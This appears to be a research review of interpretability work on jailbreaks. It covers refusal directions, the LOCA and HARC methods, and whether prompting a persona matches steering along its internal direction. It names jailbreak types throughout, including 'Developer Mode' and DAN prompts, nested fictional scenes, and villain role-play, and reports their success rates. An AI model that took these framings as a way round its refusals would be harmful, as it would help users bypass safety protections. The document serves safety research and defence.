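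Different jailbreaks do share an internal component, as Ball and colleagues conclude, but it may only be the loss of refusal. Each jailbreak vector is the difference between the model's activations on prompts it tends to answer and on prompts it tends to refuse, so subtracting it should restore refusal whatever the jailbreak was. The result shows that a villain persona and a nonsense string have a similar effect on refusal by the end of the prompt, but not that they produce it in the same way. The activations also formed separate clusters for different jailbreaks, and in two of the models the clusters for prompts with evil personas were close to each other. This suggests that role-play affects the activations in its own way, even if that isn't what stops the model from refusing.

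Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should explain each successful prompt separately. Their method, LOCA, searches for the fewest internal changes that restore refusal. It compares a jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused, using a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into features. It then sets one feature at one token to its value in the plain request and checks the effect before choosing the next change. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about six changes restored refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed even with 20.

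One of Kumar and Ahuja's examples is a prompt that tells the model it is running in a privileged "Developer Mode". Two changes restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, at the point where the assistant's reply begins, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the prompt hid the harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. Neither feature represents a character, but this prompt gives the model little character to play. They did not publish a comparable case study of a prompt that asks the model to play a villain.

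Their explanations also have limits. They counted refusal as restored when the model's first token matched the one from the original refusal, but the rest of the reply may not have been a refusal. When they looked for changes in an earlier layer of the same example, the last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, and they couldn't explain why.

Restoring refusal is weaker evidence than it seems. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. Replacing the model's full activations with those from a refused request restored refusal every time, but activations from a harmless request worked just as well, because the disruption itself broke the jailbreak. Adding the harm direction did restore refusal more often than adding a random direction of the same size, by 34 and 17 percentage points, so what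 the direction represents explained some of the effect. The random vectors that Ball and colleagues used also stopped 29–43% of jailbreaks, sometimes by making the model produce fragments of text instead of answers.

These experiments suggest that role-play jailbreaks, like most others, work in their last step by weakening refusal. The earlier steps may be specific to role-play, and could include a villain's values, a charitable reading of the user or an instruction to stay in character. To find out, researchers would have to remove the persona direction in both role-play jailbreaks and equally successful jailbreaks without a character. If refusal returned only in the role-play jailbreaks, the persona would be part of a separate mechanism.

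### Training models to refuse what they recognise

If a jailbreak leaves the recognition of harm intact, a developer could try to make that recognition trigger refusal more reliably. Chua and colleagues designed HARC, short for "harmfulness-and-refusal coupling", to do this. For each harmful training prompt, their method calculates a penalty:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities of the model's activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the target for both. Suppose m is 0.5 and a prompt scores 0.6 on harmfulness but −0.1 on refusal, as a DAN prompt might. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.6, so training raises the refusal score. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any score above 0. A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply, to catch requests that the model recognises as harmful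 only once it begins to answer.

The formula doesn't directly link the two scores, since it just adds one penalty to the other. Chua and colleagues expect the link to form over the course of training, and the two directions did become much more similar in the layers they trained. They compared HARC with ordinary training on the same harmful requests and refusals:

| Test | Llama: original | Llama: ordinary training | Llama: HARC | Qwen: original | Qwen: ordinary training | Qwen: HARC |
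|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fictional scenes succeed | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Persuasive rewriting succeeds | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Hiding the request in code succeeds | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Model refuses harmless requests | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

The nested scenes, which come from an attack called DeepInception, are the closest thing to role-play in the table. HARC reduced their success rate to nearly zero but helped much less against requests hidden in code. The theory predicts this difference because the code-based prompts scored low on harmfulness to begin with, so the training had little to strengthen.

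The low rate of unnecessary refusals is also encouraging, but it may not come from linking harm with refusal. HARC also penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless requests, and the ordinary training had no such penalty. Chua and colleagues also found that anyone with access to the weights can undo HARC with a small amount of harmful training. They didn't test attackers who know how the defence works.

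After the training, DAN prompts produced activations similar to those of plain harmful requests, but Chua and colleagues don't report how often DAN still succeeded. They also didn't test whether the model could still play a villain in a harmless story. Other safety training can interfere with role-play. In Qin and colleagues' tests, STAR-1, a model trained to reason about safety rules, complied with 2.7% of harmful role-play requests, but it scored 0.43 for staying in character, compared with 0.92 for the original model.

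## Is prompting a persona the same as activating its internal direction?

Prompting a persona and steering along its direction can change a model's answers in the same way, but they can also have opposite effects. In one set of experiments, some steering had the same effect as a dozen or more examples in the prompt. In another, a persona that was among the safest when prompted became the most dangerous when steered. A steering experiment therefore shows what an internal change can do, but showing that a role-play prompt makes the same change requires other evidence.

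### Following a persona through a growing prompt

If text activates a persona state, adding more text by the same persona should move the activations further towards that state. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three personas, defined by psychopathy, agreeableness and an interest in science. Each prompt listed up to 128 first-person statements by one persona and ended with a line introducing another statement. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of that line, which was the same in every prompt.

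To get a vector for each persona, they averaged the activations from three prompts that each contained 128 other statements by that persona. They then described each new activation as a mixture of the three vectors, with coefficients that add up to 1. For prompts made of psychopathy statements, the results were:

| Number of statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
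| Share of variation the three vectors account for | 0% | 2% | 5% | 16% | 33% | 72% |

The final coefficient averaged 0.96 across the three personas. When a prompt mixed statements about psychopathy and science, the coefficient for psychopathy rose almost in proportion to its share of the statements. The coefficients therefore behave like probabilities that the model updates with new evidence. Yan and colleagues found a closer match to the correct Bayesian probabilities in small transformers that they trained from scratch on artificial data, where they could calculate those probabilities. In those models, changing the coefficients also changed the predictions as expected.

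The coefficients at the two ends of the table are weaker evidence than the gradual rise between them. They have to start at one third because the prompts are identical when they contain no statements. They end near 1 partly because the vectors came from the same kind of prompt. When the researchers rebuilt a vector from two of its three prompts and measured the third prompt against it, the coefficient averaged 0.94, so the final 0.96 mostly reflects the similarity between activations from two long prompts by the same persona. Even with the gradual rise, the three vectors account for only 16% of the variation after 16 statements.

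The coefficients may also track something simpler than a persona, such as word choice. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pattern was clearest after the first layer, when the model has done little more than combine information about the words in the prompt. Statements about science use different words from statements about exploiting people, and that difference could be enough to separate them.

A second version of the experiment used yes/no questions, so the researchers could compare the coefficients with the model's behaviour. In Llama, the coefficient correlated at 0.92 with how strongly the model favoured the persona's answer. But both rise as the prompt gets longer, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Yan and colleagues describe their evidence from pre-trained models as observational and leave steering along these persona vectors to future work.

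### A formula for examples and steering together

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined prompting and steering in one experiment. They filled a conversation with up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a given statement, each followed by the answer a persona would give. Then they asked a similar new question while steering the model towards or away from the persona. Their main personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism. Half of each persona's answers were "Yes" and half were "No", so pushing the model towards "Yes" wouldn't have made it match the persona.

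Their formula gives the log odds of the persona's answer, which is the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the opposite answer. Log odds of 0 mean 50%, and positive values mean that the persona's answer is the more likely one:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering, which is negative when researchers steer away from the persona. b is the starting log odds, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. γ and α set how fast the evidence from examples builds up. If α is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before. The formula is Bayes' rule with steering treated as a change in the prior.

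Take some invented values: b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The formula becomes

log odds = 2m − 4 + √N

With four examples and no steering, the log odds are −4 + 2 = −2, which is a probability of about 12%. One unit of steering adds 2, giving log odds of 0 and a probability of 50%. Adding 12 more examples instead has exactly the same effect, because √16 = 4. Other combinations give these probabilities:

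| Examples | Steering away (m = −1) | No steering | Steering towards (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The same steering adds 38 percentage points in the middle of the range but only about 10 near either end. A model can therefore seem unaffected by a growing prompt and then change quite suddenly. The number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more likely one is

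N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the example, this is 36 when steering away from the persona, 16 without steering and 4 when steering towards it.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers separately for each persona and model, then predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The fit was about as good in two other small models and in Llama-3.1-70B, which needed far fewer examples to take on a persona.

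The formula works only for moderate steering. When the steering was too strong, the answers went back towards 50%, even after many examples of the persona. The formula also fitted a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. So it seems to describe how examples and steering combine in general.

Two influences can also add up without working in the same way. Examples could make the persona more likely while steering directly favours certain answers, and their effects on the log odds might still add. In a side experiment, Bigelow and colleagues found that the steering vector computed after even one example pointed in a clearly different direction from the one computed without examples, which suggests that the internal changes differ.

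In the table, four examples with steering and 16 examples without it both give 50%. A better test would compare the two setups on other questions, including harmful requests. If both put the model in the same persona state, its answers to those questions should also match.

### The conscientious persona

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *Persona Non Grata*. They designed 25 personality profiles based on the Big Five traits. One profile was neutral, ten changed a single trait, and the rest combined traits, including profiles for narcissism and psychopathy. To prompt a persona, they put a description of about 50 words in the system prompt, with adjectives such as "careless" and "disorganized". To steer towards a persona, they left out the description and added an internal direction for each of its traits. They found these directions by comparing sentences that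 showed a trait strongly with sentences that showed little of it.

They then gave four models about 380 harmful requests. These are the average attack success rates:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompted personas | Steered personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 3.5% |

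When prompted, the same personas tended to be dangerous in every model, with rank correlations between models of 0.71–0.96 (1 means an identical order). Li and colleagues report that the steered rankings differ much more between models and that the prompted rankings don't predict them. One of their tables lists a correlation of 0.70 between the steered rankings in Llama and Gemma, but the rates they publish for each persona give only about 0.24.

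The clearest reversal was in Llama. A conscientious and agreeable persona had an attack success rate of 3.8% when prompted, but 81.8% when steered, the highest of any steered persona. When asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, the prompted version refused, while the steered version called plagiarism a vital part of academic work and began listing strategies. The careless persona's rate fell from 41.4% when prompted to 29.5% when steered.

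Across all 24 non-neutral personas, however, the reversal in Llama is only a tendency. The rank correlation between prompting and steering was −0.37, which could be due to chance (p = 0.074). Most steered personas were dangerous, with 16 of the 24 having rates above 60%.

Li and colleagues conclude that Llama is more vulnerable to steering, and Gemma and Qwen to prompting. The result for Llama is clear, but the steering may have been too weak in the other models. The researchers used the same steering strength in all four models, and checked only in Llama whether steering expressed the traits about as strongly as prompting did. Gemma's average rate with steering was the same as with a neutral prompt, and every steered persona's rate was between 9.5% and 11.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma's safety training resists this kind of change, but weak steering could also explain the result.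 Without the same check in Gemma and Qwen, the difference between models shows little about their safety.

### Does the refusal direction explain the reversal?

The proposed cause is that some trait directions point partly away from refusal. The table compares the attack success rates in Llama with each trait's cosine similarity to the refusal direction:

| Trait | High, prompted | Low, prompted | High, steered | Low, steered | Similarity to refusal |
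|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10.5% | 10.8% | 81.0% | 40.7% | −0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4% | 41.4% | 77.2% | 29.5% | −0.16 |
| Extraversion | 5.6% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 62.5% | −0.03 |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 11.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% | −0.11 |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 62.5% | +0.08 |

The conscientiousness direction points away from refusal about as much as the compliant persona's did in Zhong and Li's experiment (−0.18 in the same model). This makes some sense, because a conscientious worker finishes the tasks they are given. The steered model often answered harmful requests thoroughly, as if they were legitimate jobs. A prompt describes an organised and kind person, who presumably wouldn't help with a crime, whereas steering pushes the model towards conscientiousness without that person's judgement.

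For four of the five traits, the geometry correctly predicts whether steering towards the high or the low version is more dangerous. The exception is extraversion, whose direction is almost at right angles to refusal. But the geometry doesn't explain the size of the effects. Steering towards low openness, low conscientiousness or low agreeableness should move the model towards refusal, yet the attack success rates were 29.5–45.3%, compared with 3.3% for the neutral prompt. Since steering these traits in either direction makes the model less safe, part of the effect probably comes from the disturbance itself. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much.

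Li and colleagues call their explanation partial and specific to Llama. It also doesn't fully cover combined traits, because the effects of individual traits don't simply add together.

### Checking strength and coherence

Steering could have made the conscientious persona more dangerous just by being stronger than the prompt. To check this, Li and colleagues had the model answer 50 everyday questions and used a judge model to score how strongly each trait came through. Of the five steering strengths they tried, the one from the main experiment came closest to prompting on average. On a scale from −2 to 2, the gap between steering and prompting was 0.41 for the conscientious persona, compared with 0.12 and 0.13 for the other two they checked. Still, a gap of 0.41 seems unlikely to explain a difference of 78 percentage points in attack success.

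They also varied the steering strength for five personas. The reversal was clearest with the weakest steering, which produced fewer harmful answers overall than prompting did. The rank correlation there was −0.90, one swap away from exactly opposite rankings. This is good evidence that the reversal doesn't depend on very strong steering. However, four of the five personas were the two most and two least dangerous of all 24 under steering, so the −0.37 figure is a better guide to how general the reversal is.

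At the main steering strength, the conscientious persona's harmful answers were coherent and on topic, so the judge wasn't just misreading garbled text. The persona's attack success rate rose in all eight categories of harm. A persona combining several dark traits, however, sometimes produced incoherent text that still counted as unsafe. The reversal also appeared in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but not clearly in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size.

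These controls make the result hard to reconcile with the idea that steering only makes a persona more likely. If that were all it did, no amount of steering could raise compliance above the persona's own rate. Llama expressed the conscientious persona about as strongly when prompted as when steered, but the prompted version complied with only 3.8% of the requests. The steered version complied with 81.8%, so steering must have done something else too. This is also the failure the earlier test was designed to detect, because the two versions behaved similarly on everyday questions but very differently on harmful ones.

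### Was it really the same persona?

A supporter of the representation account could reply that the steering never produced the same persona state as the prompt. Li and colleagues built the persona by summing separate directions for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and the sum may not match the state of a model playing someone with both traits. They also took the directions from finished sentences about the traits, whereas Chen and colleagues' method uses replies that the model writes in character.

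*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only the text and token positions that supplied the activations, and this made large differences to how often steering worked. In one task, activations from just before an answer worked reliably, while those from after the answer worked much less well. A direction taken from a completed sentence could therefore capture the signs of a trait in text without the state that leads a model to act on it.

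A direct comparison of the activations seems to support this reply. In Llama, a persona prompt produced very similar activations with and without added examples (cosine similarity 0.83–0.92). Steering produced much less similar activations, with values as low as 0.11–0.20 in some later layers. It also moved them three to five times as far from their normal values as the prompts did. But Li and colleagues appear to have used steering four times as strong for this comparison as in the main experiment, which would exaggerate the difference.

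The reply defends the idea that prompts work through persona states, but it also weakens much of the evidence for it. If adding the "conscientious" direction doesn't create a conscientious persona, then adding a "compliant persona" direction may not create the state behind a role-play jailbreak either.

Another limitation is that Li and colleagues tested personality profiles, not jailbreak characters. Their prompts listed adjectives but gave no scenario or instructions for answering the request, and they had a much smaller effect than the full role-play prompts that Lu and colleagues used on other models. A smuggler character has a job, a past and reasons to help, which five personality scores can't describe. Directions taken from real jailbreak characters might match the effects of their prompts better. The reversal shows that prompting and steering can have different effects, but not how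 often this happens in actual jailbreaks.

### Outside the range of any prompt

Steering can also put a model in a state that no text would produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A finite set of prompts, such as all those up to a given length, can produce only finitely many activation vectors at a given layer, and these are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves an activation away from one of these points, and the chance that it lands exactly on another is zero. Even if someone chose the vector to hit another point at one token, the activations would almost certainly differ again at the next. They also searched three models for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations and found none.

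The theorem rules out an exact match, which is a very strict standard. Adding 0.0001 to a whole number never gives another whole number, but the difference usually doesn't matter. Similarly, a steered activation might be close enough to a natural one for the model to behave identically, and the theorem applies even to steering too weak to have any effect. Still, Mishra and colleagues are right to warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same thing.

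The size of the change is easier to interpret. In the two-number example, the pirate direction was (3, 4), which has length 5. Suppose a real role-play prompt moves the activation by only (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1. Adding the full direction then moves the activation five times as far as the prompt does. Even if that larger change makes the model comply, the prompt's smaller change might have no effect.

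Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this gap in two word tasks. Qwen had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English words into Spanish. They compared prompts that contained correct examples with prompts that had the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. Steering worked well on the shuffled prompts, but the steering vectors were 77 times as large as the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Vectors shrunk to the natural size had almost no effect.

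The results show that steering can produce the right answers without reproducing the state that leads to those answers in ordinary use. They don't show that persona steering is equally unnatural, because neither task involved a persona and the researchers had chosen settings where steering was especially effective.

Shih and colleagues also found a case in which an internal edit did reproduce such a state. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its position after each one. They then changed the model's internal value for a written position without changing the text. The model continued from the edited position on the next move in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the model was using the edited value as a position rather than simply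 being pushed towards a particular answer.

This suggests a standard for personas too. A model that has really taken on a persona should use it to answer new questions, both harmless and harmful. By this standard, Li and colleagues' steering didn't put Llama into the conscientious persona, because Llama refuses harmful requests when it is prompted to adopt that persona.

### What steering can show about a prompt

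When researchers add a direction to a model's activations and the model complies, they learn that this change can cause compliance. For an open model, that is a security problem in itself, since anyone with the weights can make the same change. But the experiment doesn't show that any prompt makes this change, or that a given jailbreak works because of it. If adding the direction has no effect, the researchers may have chosen a poor direction or added too little of it.

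Experiments that start from a real jailbreak and remove something are more informative. Lu and colleagues started from the internal state that role-play prompts had produced, then used activation capping to bring its component along the Assistant Axis back towards the Assistant's usual range. The objections to adding large vectors apply less here. However, the axis comes from hundreds of different roles, so it isn't specific to what a particular jailbreak character changes.

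A stronger test would measure how a real jailbreak character changes the model's activations, and then remove or transplant only that change. Researchers could rewrite a working role-play prompt with the Assistant in place of the character, keeping the scenario, instructions and length the same. They would then run both versions on the same text and subtract their activations at each layer and token. This would capture the natural size of the change, which can vary from token to token, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a similar subtraction to measure what a prompt does inside a model, and then trains steering to imitate it.

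The researchers should measure the change on harmless questions, such as ones about the weather, because a change measured on harmful requests could include the loss of refusal, as it probably did in Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors. A change measured on harmless questions can't include a decision to answer a harmful request, though it could still include a general willingness to go along with the user.

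Researchers could then subtract this change while the model answers a harmful request in character. If refusals returned more often than after subtracting a random change of the same size, the jailbreak would depend on the character's internal state. They could also add the change when the model gets the same request without the character. If the model then complied, the internal state would be enough to replace the character's description. In both tests, the model should still answer harmless questions, but in a different character.

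The transplant could fail simply because later layers can still read the original text through attention and undo the change. In the word tasks, Shih and colleagues found that replacing the model's activation at one layer with the one from the correct prompt had less than 2% of the effect of also replacing it at all the remaining layers. Researchers would therefore have to transplant the character's state across many layers and tokens. But transplanting everything would carry over the whole effect of the prompt and teach them nothing about the persona, so they would need to limit the transplant to the part that changes with the character.
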